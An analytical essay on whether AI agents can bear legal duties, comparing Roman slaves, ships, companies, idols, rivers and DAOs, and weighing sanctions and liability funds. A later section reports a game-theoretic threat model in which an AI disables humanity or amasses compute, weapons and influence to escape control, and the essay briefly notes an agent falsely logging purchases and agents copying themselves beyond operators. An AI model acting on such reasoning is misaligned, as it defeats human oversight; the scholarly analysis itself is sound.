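Under Roman law, when a slave committed theft, damage or another wrong, the victim sued the master, who could either pay or hand over the slave. Gaius thought it unjust for a master to lose more than the slave because of the slave's misdeed. The chapter *Delicts by Slaves*, which Cambridge published online in 2010, traces the rule to private vengeance, and the payment to an agreed price for giving up revenge. Liability followed the slave, so the victim sued the new owner if the master had sold the slave,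 or the former slave if the master had freed him. Gaius wrote that if the slave died a natural death, handing over the body was enough.

An AI agent's owner could abuse such a rule. An owner that owed $5 million could hand over the agent's files, keep a copy and go on trading.

The owner of a horse that kicked someone could also hand it over instead of paying. *Book IV* has a separate word for such damage, *pauperies*, on the ground that an animal without reason cannot do wrong. If a bear ran away and then hurt someone, its former owner owed nothing, because ownership ended when it escaped. But the Roman magistrates called aediles set a stricter rule, which forbade people to keep dogs, boars, bears or lions near public roads and made those who disobeyed pay for injuries. The aediles' rule is the better model for an AI agent that copies itself beyond its operator's control, since it puts a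 duty on the keeper before anything escapes.

By Justinian's time, fathers no longer handed over children who had done wrong, a practice that *Book IV* condemns as inhuman. Owners could still lawfully hand over slaves.

### The ship as defendant

Someone harmed by a ship can often sue the ship itself. The court arrests the ship and, if nobody settles the claim, sells it and pays the claimant from the proceeds. Lawyers call this an action in rem (against a thing), as opposed to in personam (against a person). It is useful because ships move around and their owners may live in countries where the claimant cannot easily sue them. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* takes this as its model for AI agents whose owners nobody can find.

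The best-known statement of the idea comes from *The Palmyra* (1827), a US Supreme Court decision. In August 1822 the American warship Grampus captured the Palmyra, an armed brig with a Spanish commission to attack enemy shipping, and sent it to Charleston. Congress had authorised courts to condemn and sell vessels that committed piracy. The lawyer opposing condemnation argued that the court could not condemn the brig until someone had been convicted of piracy.

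Justice Joseph Story disagreed. He wrote, "The thing is here primarily considered as the offender", so the court needed no conviction. He added that no Act of Congress provided for punishing the individuals for these acts, so requiring a conviction would have made the law useless.

The brig still went free. The judges could not agree on whether to condemn it, so the lower court's decision to return it stood. But they agreed that the captain of the Grampus had good reason to be suspicious, and they cancelled an award of $10,288.58 for the capture. One reason for suspicion was that the Spanish papers described a 93-ton schooner, while the Palmyra was a 160-ton brig under a different captain. Even a large wooden ship was hard to match to its papers, and software is easier to alter.

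A maritime lien is an even stronger form of claim. Corcione (2013), in *Bring the vessel to court*, describes it as a charge that attaches to the ship when the harm occurs and stays with it when the owner sells, even if the buyer didn't know about the charge. Owners who come to court to defend the ship can become personally liable for the whole claim, but if they stay away, the claimant gets only what the ship is worth.

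A similar lien on an AI agent would stop its owner from escaping a debt by selling the agent. But arresting a ship deprives the owner of its use, while the owner of an arrested agent may have another copy.

English judges eventually rejected the idea that the ship is the defendant. In 1987 a fire broke out on the Indian Grace while it was carrying munitions from Sweden to Cochin, in India, and the crew threw some of the shells overboard. The Indian government sued the shipping company in Cochin over the missing shells and won about £7,200. It had also begun an action in rem in England for about £2.6 million, the value of the whole cargo, according to Casemine's case summary, *Republic of India and Others v. India Steamship Company Ltd*. A British statute prevents a claimant who has won abroad from suing the same party again on the same grounds. India argued that the parties were different,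 because it had sued the company in Cochin and the ship in England.

The House of Lords decided against India in October 1997. Lord Steyn compared legal fictions to scaffolding that builders take down when the building is finished. He said the idea that a ship can be a defendant "was always a fiction", and that the owner was the real defendant from the moment the claimant served the papers. As a result, India lost its chance of recovering £2.6 million.

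Corcione objects that this does not explain maritime liens. If the owner is the real defendant, it is odd that an innocent person who bought the ship after the collision can lose it. Lord Steyn expressly left liens out of his analysis. But it may be possible to explain liens without treating the ship as guilty. A bank with a mortgage on a house can also keep its claim when the house is sold, even though the house is not the borrower. According to Corcione, the United States is almost alone in still treating the ship as a person.

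The case also shows why a law on AI agents should specify whether an agent and its company are separate defendants. A buyer who wins a small sum from the agent may still be able to sue the company for the rest if the two are separate, but the first judgment might bar that second suit if a court treats them as the same party.

### Companies, from souls to fines

The Roman jurist Ulpian wrote that the members of a corporate body do not owe what the body owes. In the thirteenth century, church lawyers had to decide whether such a body, such as the clergy of a cathedral, could sin. Pope Innocent IV, whom historians often credit with the idea of the *persona ficta*, or fictitious person, opposed excommunicating corporate bodies because they had no souls and the punishment would have harmed innocent members. The English judge Edward Coke reasoned similarly in 1612 that a corporation could not commit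 treason.

A corporation had no soul, but it could own property, make contracts through its officers, owe money and pay damages out of its own funds. In 1855 the British Parliament made limited liability widely available.

In *Salomon v Salomon* (1897), the House of Lords held that a company was a separate person even from a man who owned almost all its shares. Aron Salomon, a London bootmaker, sold his business to a new company in which he held 20,001 of the 20,007 shares and his wife and children held the other six. Part of the price was a secured debt of £10,000 to Salomon, which ranked ahead of what the company owed its ordinary suppliers. When the company failed, the suppliers got nothing. The liquidator argued that the company was only Salomon under another name, but the Lords held that its debts were not his. Salomon was both the owner and a creditor with priority, like a Roman master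 who deducted what his slave owed him.

Courts also stopped excusing companies from crimes. In 1909 the United States Supreme Court upheld a $108,000 fine on the New York Central railroad, whose managers had paid illegal rebates to a sugar refiner. The court attributed the managers' acts to the company because the managers had been doing its business. The railroad could not be imprisoned, and the fine fell indirectly on its shareholders, most of whom had probably never heard of the rebates.

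The company has outlasted many of its critics, and it is the precedent most often copied in proposals for AI agents. When a company cannot be held to account, it has usually run out of money, as Salomon's suppliers discovered. But a threat to a company's money can change what it does, because its managers can read a law, as a railroad's managers can read one on rebates, and decide to obey it.

### An idol with a guardian

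Lord Shaw's judgment in *Pramatha Nath Mullick vs Pradyumna Kumar Mullick* (1925) concerned a family idol in Calcutta. Mutty Lal Mullick, a wealthy man who died in 1846, had installed it in his house and left 600 rupees a month for its worship. His widow later left a much larger endowment. By the 1910s his three grandsons were taking turns to look after the idol for a year each. One of them, Pramatha, had moved it to his own house during his turns. When he wanted to move it again in 1917, his brother Pradyumna objected that a deed of 1888 forbade it.

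The Privy Council in London, which then heard final appeals from India, rejected a lawyer's argument in the case that the idol was simply property and that the brothers' father could have thrown it into the river if he had liked. Lord Shaw called the idol a "juristic entity" that could sue and be sued. Its human custodian, or shebait, managed its affairs with powers like those of someone managing an infant heir's estate. If the idol was to move, the court had to respect its will, "expressed through his guardian".

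Most of the duties in the case were owed to the idol, which people had to feed, change and put to rest at night. But an idol can also have duties. In 1969 the Supreme Court of India held that a Hindu deity could owe income tax, which the shebaits who managed its estate paid from that estate.

The arrangement was weak because each brother could claim to speak for the idol while arguing for what he wanted himself. Lord Shaw noticed that nobody else was speaking for the idol, although the outcome might seriously affect its interests. The Privy Council sent the case back to the court in Calcutta to appoint a disinterested "next friend" for the idol and to let the women of the family, who could worship the idol but not manage it, take part.

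A court hearing a case against an AI agent would have a similar problem. The operator would be the obvious party to speak for the agent, but would also stand to gain the most if the agent took the blame.

In 2019, the Supreme Court of India ruled on a dispute over a site in Ayodhya. A mosque had stood there from the sixteenth century until a crowd demolished it in 1992, and many Hindus believe the site is the birthplace of the god Ram. The claimants included the infant Ram, as an idol, and the birthplace, both suing through a human next friend. The court accepted the idol as a legal person, but explained that the law attaches personality to the religious purpose behind the idol rather than to the physical object. It refused to treat the land as a person, partly because doing so could have extinguished everyone else's claims to it based on one group's faith.

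The court awarded the site for a temple, which a trust was to build. Because the demolition had been unlawful, it also ordered the authorities to give five acres elsewhere to the Sunni Central Waqf Board, which had claimed the site for Muslims. Any compensation ordered in the case therefore came from the public. Nobody asked the idol, which had won its claim, to answer for what people had done in its name.

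The refusal to accept the birthplace as a legal person matters for AI agents because granting personhood can take rights away from outsiders. A creditor who can seize a piece of software today might not be able to once it becomes a legal person with its own rights.

### Two rivers in India and one in New Zealand

On 20 March 2017, a New Zealand Act making the Whanganui River a legal person received royal assent. On the same day, the High Court of Uttarakhand, in northern India, declared the Ganges and the Yamuna legal persons. A higher court suspended the Indian rivers' status less than four months later, but the Whanganui is still a legal person.

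New Zealand's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* gave the Whanganui River "all the rights, powers, duties, and liabilities of a legal person". *Fluid Personality* (Collins and Esterling, 2019) describes it as the first legislation in the world to declare a river a legal person. The Act put into effect a settlement between the Crown and the river's Māori people, who had signed a deed with the government in 2014. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* states that, in Māori legal thought, the river has already fulfilled its own duty by existing.

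An office called Te Pou Tupua acts for the river. The tribes with interests in the river nominate one of its two members, and the government nominates the other. The members must act in the river's interests and are not personally liable for what they do in good faith in that role. An advisory group supports them, and the Auditor-General audits the office.

The financial provisions are narrower than the declaration. Parliament exempted the river from some liabilities for the land the river received from the Crown, left others with the Crown, and made the office responsible for the rest. The fund exists to support the river's health and well-being, and nobody may sell or mortgage the riverbed that came from the Crown. Even a farmer who won a large judgment against the river might therefore have trouble collecting it.

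The Act also leaves existing private property rights unchanged and gives the river no ownership of its water. Someone who wants to take water does not need Te Pou Tupua's consent. Much of the river's status consists of duties that fall on officials rather than on the river. Officials must take account of the status when they make planning decisions and explain in writing how they did so. These duties have some practical effect, because the river's supporters can challenge the explanations.

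The Indian court also gave its rivers the rights, duties and liabilities of a person. It named three officials to act for them: the director of the national programme to clean up the Ganges, the state's chief secretary and the state's advocate general. Unlike the New Zealand Parliament, it had no settlement to build on and did not create a fund or limit the rivers' liability.

The Uttarakhand government appealed, arguing that the rivers also flow through several other states, where its officials had no control. It also asked whether flood victims could sue the chief secretary, and whether the state would have to pay. This was a serious worry because floods in the state had killed thousands of people in 2013. The Supreme Court of India stayed the ruling in July 2017.

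The High Court meant to protect the rivers from pollution and probably gave little thought to what they might owe. But because it gave them all the liabilities of a person, they could be sued. A statute that made AI agents legal persons in one sentence would raise the same questions the first time one caused an expensive accident.

### Organisations that run on code

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that makes decisions by a vote of the people who hold its digital tokens. Programs on a blockchain carry out many of those decisions. Some DAOs never register as companies, so it can be unclear who or what can be sued.

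Ooki DAO ran a platform for trading digital assets with borrowed money. A company started the platform and handed control to token holders in 2021. According to the American futures regulator, it did so partly to put the platform beyond the reach of the authorities. The regulator sued the DAO in September 2022 for operating without registration, and delivered the court papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum.

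In December 2022 a federal judge in California held that the regulator could sue the DAO as an unincorporated association, a group of people who pursue a common purpose without forming a company. He had also wanted the regulator to serve the court papers on identifiable token holders, and it served the two founders. Nobody defended the DAO, and in June 2023 the court ordered it to pay $643,542 and take down its website.

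The regulator counted people as members if they had voted with their tokens. Summer Mersinger, one of its commissioners, dissented, partly because this penalised people for taking part in the DAO's decisions. Someone who voted on an unrelated matter might share responsibility for the platform, while someone with more tokens who never voted would not. Her objection seems fair, but it is about which people should be held responsible, not whether the software should have been the defendant instead.

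Private lawsuits can target token holders more directly. In *Sarcuni v bZx DAO* (2023), users of the platform's earlier version sued after losing about $1.7 million in a theft. Another federal court in California let their claims proceed on the theory that the token holders were partners in an ordinary partnership, which can make them personally liable for all its debts. In 2024 a judge took a similar view of Lido DAO and let claims against several of its investors proceed.

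These were early rulings on whether the claims could proceed, so the token holders might still have won. But the rulings show a risk of doing business through software that has no legal form. If no statute creates a separate debtor, a court may hold the people behind the software liable for the whole debt.

### Did any of them follow a duty?

John Nelson's gun, the Palmyra, the Mullick idol and the three rivers did not follow duties themselves. A duty to avoid piracy could guide the ship's captain, and a duty to pay the idol's taxes could guide its shebait. The same is mostly true of companies, which follow rules through their directors and employees. The programs behind Ooki DAO executed trades by themselves, but could not have detected that the platform needed to register.

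The Roman slave is the exception, because a slave who ran a shop could understand a contract, keep it because it was a contract, and feel ashamed of breaking it. Roman lawyers recognized this. They treated a slave's theft as a wrong and a horse's kick as mere damage, and they let the victim sue a slave directly once the master had freed him. The ability to follow duties made slaves useful as managers, but while they remained slaves, the creditor's remedy was against the master, the fund or the slave's body.

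In most of these cases, collective acceptance made some property available for claims, gave humans the role of acting for the entity, or did both. The entities' duties can still be real. In *Salomon*, the Lords held, and meant literally, that the company owed the money rather than its owner.

The status provided more than money. Pramatha and Pradyumna could not treat the Mullick idol as their own, and the court could appoint someone to represent its interests, even against both of them. In New Zealand, the river's status brought a Māori understanding of it into ordinary planning law. But these benefits mostly concern what people owe the entity, so they are weak evidence that making something a legal person will lead it to treat others better.

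### The reply that an AI agent can act for itself

A supporter of duties for AI agents can accept all this and answer that AI agents are different because they can act for themselves. The Palmyra needed a captain, and the Whanganui needs two people to read its letters. The parts supplier's agent reads its own letters, and it made the promise, chose the manufacturer and could have held the shipment back. If someone had sued the agent, it could have replied to the court, which Ooki DAO did not do.

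This difference is real and matters a good deal before a loss occurs. It makes no sense to tell a gun to be careful, but some of the purchasing assistants in the experiment on environmental certificates followed a costly rule every time. An agent that reliably followed such rules would be more like a conscientious manager than any ship. A law that gave it duties could influence its conduct directly, if its operator or developer let those duties affect what it does.

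After a loss, the buyer still needs someone who can pay. Roman shop managers could do everything an AI agent can do in a shop and more, and Roman law made the owner pay the whole debt because people who dealt with the shop relied on the owner's credit. The same reason applies to an AI agent, unless the people who deal with it know they can rely only on its fund.

An AI agent's ability to speak also doesn't settle whose interests it speaks for. The shebaits of the Mullick idol could speak, but the court still wanted someone disinterested to represent it. An AI agent's operator can write its instructions, change its memory or replace it before the hearing. Its testimony might be useful, especially if the court also had the logs, but a judge would be unwise to let the agent alone represent the fund from which the buyer hopes to collect.

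The reply would be stronger if future agents kept their promises more reliably than people do, controlled their own money and could not be altered by their operators without a court's permission. They would then be more like a freed slave, who became liable in his own name, than like a ship or a river, because they could both follow a duty and pay compensation for breaching it. But each of those conditions would need evidence, and a statute that called the agent a person would not provide it. Delaware's draft law puts AI agents in the position of company managers, which is closer to that of the slave in charge of the shop.

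The table compares the precedents. "Through people" in the last column means that humans followed the duty on the entity's behalf.

| Precedent | What people accepted | Duties that followed | Who acted for it | Whose money paid | How it failed or ended | Did it follow a duty itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deodand | An object that killed someone was forfeit | The owner had to give it up or pay | Nobody | The owner's, to the Crown | Courts quashed most awards; Parliament abolished it in 1846 | No |
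| Roman slave | A slave could trade with a fund but remained property | The master had to pay debts, and pay for wrongs or hand over the slave | The slave in business, the master in court | The master's, sometimes only up to the fund | Surrender of children fell out of use; that of slaves was still law under Justinian | Yes, but the master answered for it |
| Ship | The ship was the offender or defendant | To satisfy claims out of its value | Its captain at sea, its owners in court | The owners', often only up to the ship's value | English judges rejected the idea in 1997; American law keeps it | No |
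| Company | A body separate from its members | To pay its debts and obey the law | Directors and employees | The company's; unpaid creditors bear the rest | Still in use; fails creditors when its money runs out | Through people |
| Hindu idol | A deity with an estate and a legal will | To pay taxes and answer lawsuits | A shebait or a next friend | Its endowment | Still in use; guardians may have interests of their own | No |
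| Whanganui River | A living whole with the status of a person | Those of a legal person, with exclusions | Two people in a public office | The office answers for most liabilities; the Crown keeps some | Still in force | No |
| Ganges and Yamuna | Rivers with the status of persons | Those of a legal person, without stated limits | Three officials | Unclear, possibly the state's | The Supreme Court of India stayed the ruling in 2017 | No |
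| Ooki DAO | A group that a regulator could sue | To register, then to pay a penalty | Token holders, but nobody in court | The DAO's, if anyone could find it | Lost by default in 2023; had to take down its website | Through people, who did not comply |

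## How an AI agent can be called to account and sanctioned

When a regulator sued Ooki DAO, nobody came to court to respond. The parts supplier's agent could reply to the buyer's complaint within seconds, but accountability requires more than a reply. Cranefield and Oren describe how elected officials in ancient Athens had to justify their conduct to the assembly ten times a year and win a vote of confidence. Those who lost the vote could face a jury, and then exile or death.

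### From the record to the consequence

Calling an agent to account requires a record of the act, a forum entitled to ask about it, an explanation the forum can check, a judgment and a consequence.

An AI agent can keep a much fuller record than most human purchasing managers. Cranefield and Oren suggest recording the relevant facts at each decision, the options the agent considered, its reasons for choosing one, and what happened next. In the parts case, the record would include the certificate as the agent saw it and the manufacturers it rejected, but some of this material may be confidential to other customers. A company must also store the record where neither the agent nor its operator can alter it. Entries need checking against invoices and delivery notes, because Vendo, the Andon Labs agent, recorded items as procured when it hadn't procured them.

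The right to question an agent comes from a contract or a law, not from the agent, and someone has to think the right is worth using. Cranefield and Oren give the example of a taxi driver who estimates that a trip will take 20 to 30 minutes. A passenger can't reasonably complain if it takes 25, and even arriving 31 minutes late may not be worth a dispute unless the passenger missed an expensive flight. A buyer who lost $5 million will certainly ask questions, but a thousand buyers who lost $50 each probably won't, so a legislature might let a regulator ask for them.

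The explanation is harder, because few people will have time to read the agent's whole record, and if the agent writes a summary, it chooses what to leave out. Cranefield and Oren propose a dialogue of "why" and "what if" questions. In their example, set after a fictional earthquake, a robot delivers supplies hours late because its map didn't show an obstacle. The human operator asks why it didn't request a new map. The robot answers that a rule allows such requests only when the map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator then lowers the limit to one hour.

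Real agents may give less reliable answers, because a language model can produce a plausible reason that played no part in its decision. One check is to rerun the same version of the agent with, say, a different certificate, to see whether the decision changes. Only the operator and the model's developer can preserve that version. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, note that keeping old versions and their data may be too expensive, so a decision that could be explained in theory can't be explained in practice.

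Judging an agent's conduct requires a standard to compare it with. A city can defend building its storm drains for a flood expected once in 20 years, rather than once in 100, if other cities do the same. Similarly, an agent that accepted a forged certificate might have an excuse if the forgery would have fooled most careful purchasing managers. Cranefield and Oren suggest testing language models as advisers at this step, but a model's opinion isn't binding, so a court, regulator or arbitrator has to give the ruling.

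Cranefield and Oren list four possible consequences: correcting the error, sanctioning whoever was responsible, compensating the victim, and preventing a repetition. The agent can help correct the error by ordering new parts, and help prevent a repetition by changing its own checklist. The supplier has to pay for the parts, and any compensation has to come from the supplier or an insurer.

An inquiry that starts with an agent may also conclude that a human was at fault. Later in the earthquake story, several mapping drones fail because the operator postponed their maintenance without asking a technician, and the operator's supervisor blames the operator.

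Some researchers call accountability "soft" when a body only has to answer questions, and "hard" when others can also sanction it or make it pay compensation. Today's AI agents can provide much of what soft accountability requires. Hard accountability still depends on people and companies. Cranefield and Oren present it as a research goal to build agents that can take part in the whole accountability process.

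### What each sanction reaches

| Sanction | Compensates the victim? | Deters? | Prevents repetition? | Expresses blame? | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizing funds | Yes, if the victim receives them | The owner; the agent only if it wants to keep them | Only if the agent can't run without them | Somewhat, though a fine can look like a price | Whoever owns the funds |
| Suspending credentials | No | The owner, who loses business | Yes, unless the agent returns under another name | Yes, if the suspension is public | Mainly the owner |
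| Restricting tasks | No | Weakly | Yes, for those tasks | A little | The agent's conduct and the owner's costs |
| Retraining | No | The developer, if it bears the cost | Yes, if the retraining works | Hardly | The model and everyone who uses it |
| Deletion | No | The owner, unless it has a copy | Only if no copy remains | Strongly | The agent, if every copy goes; the owner loses its value |

Seizing funds is the only sanction that compensates anyone, and it usually penalizes the owner, because the money is the owner's. An agent with no living owner might be an exception. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* describes a hypothetical agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and is still running years after its owner's death. Seizing its money could compensate a victim and also stop the agent once it could no longer pay for the servers.

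Restricting tasks is the most precise sanction. A regulator could let the supplier's agent go on buying parts but require a human to approve any unfamiliar certificate. But such restrictions may accumulate and spread to agents that don't need them. In the earthquake story, a drone that apparently came from a warm country crashes because its battery check didn't account for the cold, and every drone then has to use a new check.

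Retraining is better for preventing repeat violations than for assigning blame. The supplier can change its agent's instructions, but only someone with access to the model's weights can retrain it. If thousands of other businesses use the same weights, retraining changes their agents too.

Software is easy to copy, which weakens deletion as a sanction, even though it sounds like the most severe one. Swiss police tried a milder sanction in 2015 on Random Darknet Shopper, a program that an art project gave $100 in bitcoin each week to spend on an online marketplace. It had bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, which were exhibited in a gallery. Abbott and Sarch report that the police seized the program along with its purchases, and that its creators later got everything back except the Ecstasy. Anyone with a copy could have continued to run the program while the police held it.

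Abbott and Sarch distinguish deterring the offender from deterring others. In 2019 they doubted that AI would respond to punishment, so on their account destroying a program is useful because it makes developers, owners and users, who would lose income from it, more careful. There is now more reason to question that doubt, because in the experiment with purchasing assistants, Grok 4.1 Fast obeyed a costly rule much more often after reading about a fine on another company.

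### No body to kick

Edward Thurlow, an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor, is said to have complained that a company has no soul to damn and no body to kick. The philosopher Peter Asaro adapted the complaint for robots, which have a body but no soul. Like a company, the supplier's agent has neither a body nor a soul.

If compensation were all that mattered, the complaint would have little force, because strict liability or insurance can provide the money. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argues that a gap in blame is harder to fill:

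1. When something causes harm, people look for someone who deserves punishment.
2. As people use more robots, robots will cause more harm.
3. So people will want to punish the robots, or the people who made them.
4. Robots don't deserve punishment, because they lack the mental capacities that blame requires. Their makers often don't deserve it either, because they neither intended the harm nor recklessly ignored the risk.
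5. So people will want to punish someone when nobody deserves it. Danaher calls this the retribution gap.

There is good evidence that people want to punish wrongdoers. In experiments, they punish those who break a group's rules even at a loss to themselves. After the 2008 financial crisis, many wanted individual bankers to suffer, not just their banks. After a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation.

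The fourth step is easier to dispute. One proposal is to treat a company's senior managers like military commanders, who answer for what their troops do. Danaher replies with the case of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whom the Americans executed for his troops' war crimes, although communications had broken down and he allegedly didn't know about them. Danaher also worries that such a rule would hold back useful robots and be hard to apply to loose networks of developers with nobody in command.

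According to Danaher, gross negligence is enough for retributive blame, but ordinary carelessness isn't. The supplier's owners let an agent approve safety-critical parts with no human reading the exchange. If that was grossly negligent, somebody deserves blame and there is no retribution gap. If everyone took proper care, people may have to accept that nobody deserves punishment.

Danaher's worry about scapegoats seems more serious. He notes that a company could make its robots look human so that people blame the robots instead of the company. A name and a friendly manner might likewise lead people to blame a software agent, even if nobody intended it.

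Abbott and Sarch ask whether courts should convict the AI itself when no identifiable person is to blame. Suppose a program that buys necessities for college dorms learns to buy Ecstasy, which its developers could not reasonably have foreseen. Most crimes require a guilty mind, and the program doesn't have one. Courts already attribute employees' intentions to companies, so they could attribute a developer's intentions to an AI. But Abbott and Sarch admit that this works less well in the hardest cases, where there may be no human with a guilty intention to attribute.

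They think a conviction could still make developers more careful and show victims that the law takes their injuries seriously. But it could also hurt innocent owners and users, give in to something like mob justice, and suggest that AI is equal to humans and so deserves rights. They conclude that punishing AI is coherent but not justified, and prefer modest changes to the criminal law for people, perhaps with wider civil liability. Their conclusion seems right for the parts supplier. Deleting its agent would condemn the sale, but a ruling that the supplier broke its duty would do the same and also let the buyer claim compensation.

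### Whom the public wants to punish

Lima and colleagues (2021) surveyed 3,315 Americans for *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* and repeated the study with a representative sample of 244. Each participant read about an AI program, a robot or a human that caused harm in medicine or war. The table gives average ratings from the main study, on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Rating | AI programs and robots | Humans |
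|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Deserved punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Awareness of the act | 0.54 | 1.92 |

Participants wanted to punish machines that they thought were barely aware of what they had done. They also doubted that punishment would deter the machine (−0.75 on a scale from −2 to 2) or serve as retribution (−0.89). They were more hopeful that the machine could learn from its wrongdoing (0.55), but that belief did not correlate with how much they wanted to punish it. They opposed letting machines hold assets (−0.96), though a machine without assets can't pay a fine.

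Participants wanted to punish the machine, but they also thought that manufacturers and others connected with it were responsible and deserved punishment. Legislators should therefore be wary of the claim that the public wants AI to take the blame instead of companies.

These results are early evidence. Most participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and they judged short stories, years before agents like Luna ran shops. Newer experiments by Eng and Yam, in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, also found that people punish machines for wrongdoing, but feel less sense of justice afterwards than when they punish humans. This weakens the argument that punishing an agent would satisfy its victims. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) reviews the research and treats the question of what would satisfy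 victims as open.

### Something to lose

On one view, the assets that survey participants refused to give machines would make an AI's duties enforceable. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider future AIs that are roughly as capable as humans and have goals that partly conflict with human ones. Under present law, such an AI would be property that its owner could delete or retrain at will. If the AI already expects to be deleted or retrained, threatening to delete it for bad conduct gives it no further reason to behave well. Similarly, if the law punished every theft by hanging, a thief would have nothing more to lose by killing the witness.

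Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a two-player game between AIs and humans. Humans "attack" an AI by actions such as shutting it down or retraining it, and an AI "attacks" by permanently stopping humans from pursuing their goals. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff and the second is the humans'.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
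| AI leaves humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The AI and humans face a prisoner's dilemma. If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AI therefore does better by attacking in either case, and the same is true for humans. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if both had held back.

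A right not to be deleted might help, but not reliably. Suppose this right gives an obedient AI a payoff of 1,500 even when humans exploit it, and leaves the humans 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to fighting for 1,000, and the humans prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone for 3,000. But the arrangement fails if a successful attack on a peaceful opponent is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, because the AI would need more than 1,000 and the humans more than 3,000, which together exceed the 3,999 available.

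Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs rights to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries. An AI could then, for example, sell a new vaccine in return for computing power to use as it liked. In their model, each deal is worth 3 to each side, and the two sides can keep dealing, whereas an attack ends the game. Each side's total gain from trade exceeds 5,000 from the 1,667th deal on. Peaceful trade then becomes the best choice for each side, provided it expects the other to trade too. If either side expects an attack, attacking first is still better.

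Once an AI has money and contracts, a court can take some of them away. It can fine the AI in proportion to the breach, or bar it from some kinds of business, as a regulator might take away a dishonest lawyer's licence. Salib and Goldstein suggest giving AIs duties to log how they use computing power, not to buy weapons or political influence, and not to improve their own capabilities without human oversight. They would set the penalty by how much closer the breach brought the AI to uncontrollable power, since such a breach may not have harmed anyone yet.

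On this view, an AI agent must have rights before it can have enforceable duties. That is plausible if "enforceable" means that the penalty deters the agent itself, but compensation doesn't require the agent to have rights. The supplier's owners could put $1 million in a fund for injured buyers, and an injured buyer could collect from it even if the agent had no right to the money and didn't know the fund existed.

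### Would the agent care, and what else would it buy?

An agent may not value what it holds. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI has a reason to want resources because it needs computing power for almost any goal. But an agent whose only goal is to fill today's orders may not care about a fine next year. Their model also assumes that trade continues for a long time. If each deal has a probability *p* of being the last, trading is worth 3/*p* on average, which exceeds 5,000 only if *p* is below 0.06%. Salib and Goldstein stress that the exact numbers don't matter, but an agent whose operator changes models every few months has little reason to expect to trade for long.

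An agent may respond to penalties even if it owns nothing. The purchasing assistants had no money of their own, yet several changed their choices when the prompt described a different fine for the company. They seem to have treated the company's loss as a reason to choose differently. For agents like these, fining the company may be enough, and giving the agents property would add little.

The rights could also be dangerous. An AI could spend its earnings on computing power, weapons or influence until it no longer feared humans or needed to trade with them. Neither fines nor lost contracts would then restrain it. Salib and Goldstein accept that this could happen, but argue that only an extremely powerful AI could reach that point. Even an AI far better than humans at everything might prefer to leave some work to them and spend its own time on more valuable tasks. They also suggest that humans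 keep the means to deter an attack, such as a system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency.

A legislature might also find the rights hard to withdraw. Salib and Goldstein think people would unite to override the rights if AIs did something frightening enough. This reassures humans, but it weakens the argument, because trade keeps the peace only while each side expects the other to go on trading. They reject a bare right against deletion partly because AIs would doubt that humans would keep honouring it. An AI that expected people to cancel its property rights after another AI's crime would have a similar doubt.

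For the supplier's agent, most of these dangers are remote. Salib and Goldstein themselves say that if humans can reliably switch a system off, it is too weak for rights to make much difference to catastrophic risk. If a regulator can stop such an agent from shipping parts and a court can order its company to pay, neither needs to give the agent something that could be taken away as a sanction.

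## Who ends up paying

If a court orders the parts supplier to pay for the buyer's $5 million loss, the buyer will collect $100,000, because that is all the supplier has. A statute that gives the supplier's agent its own duty could raise or lower that amount. To find out which, a legislator can compare how much the victim recovers, and how much each human party stands to lose, before and after the agent gets its new status. If both amounts fall, the statute has only moved the cost of the harm onto the victim.

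The table applies this test to the parts case. The developer of the underlying model loses nothing in any row.

| Arrangement | Buyer recovers | Owners can lose | Buyer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| No statute, so the company owes | $100,000 | $100,000 | $4.9 million |
| The agent owes instead of the company and has no money | Nothing | Nothing | $5 million |
| The agent owes instead of the company, and the owners put $1 million in a fund | $1 million | $1 million | $4 million |
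| The same fund, but the company also guarantees the debt | $1.1 million | $1.1 million | $3.9 million |
| The agent owes, and an insurer covers it up to $5 million | $5 million | The premiums | Nothing |

The second row only shifts a $100,000 loss from the owners to the buyer. The third row is much better for the buyer than present law, but only because of the fund. A legislature could make the company set up the same fund without giving the agent any status, and the buyer would then recover $1.1 million. A bill is therefore worth comparing both with present law and with a law that requires the same fund but leaves the duty where it is.

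The result also depends on whether the owner already has limited liability. An owner who has $6 million and trades without a company owes the buyer the full $5 million today. Under the arrangement in the second row, that owner's customers would get no compensation instead of full compensation. Supporters of a bill can make it look harmless by assuming that every business that uses agents already has limited liability.

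The test measures only how much money people recover, but a statute that gave buyers the right to see the agent's logs might be worth having even if nobody recovered more.

### What a precaution is worth to the owners

The amount the owners can lose also affects whether the harm happens. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that the supplier causes a $5 million loss. Having an outside laboratory test every batch would cost $60,000 a year and cut the chance to 0.5%. The tests would be worth having because they would reduce the expected harm by $75,000 a year, from $100,000 to $25,000.

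Owners who can lose only $100,000 skip the tests, because cutting the risk by 1.5 percentage points saves them just $1,500 a year. To save $60,000, they would need at least $4 million at stake. A $1 million fund would give an injured buyer ten times as much as the supplier's present assets, but it would raise the owners' saving to only $15,000, so they would still skip the tests.

An agent that treats its promise as a reason to act might still want the tests, but the owners pay the laboratory and can change the agent's instructions.

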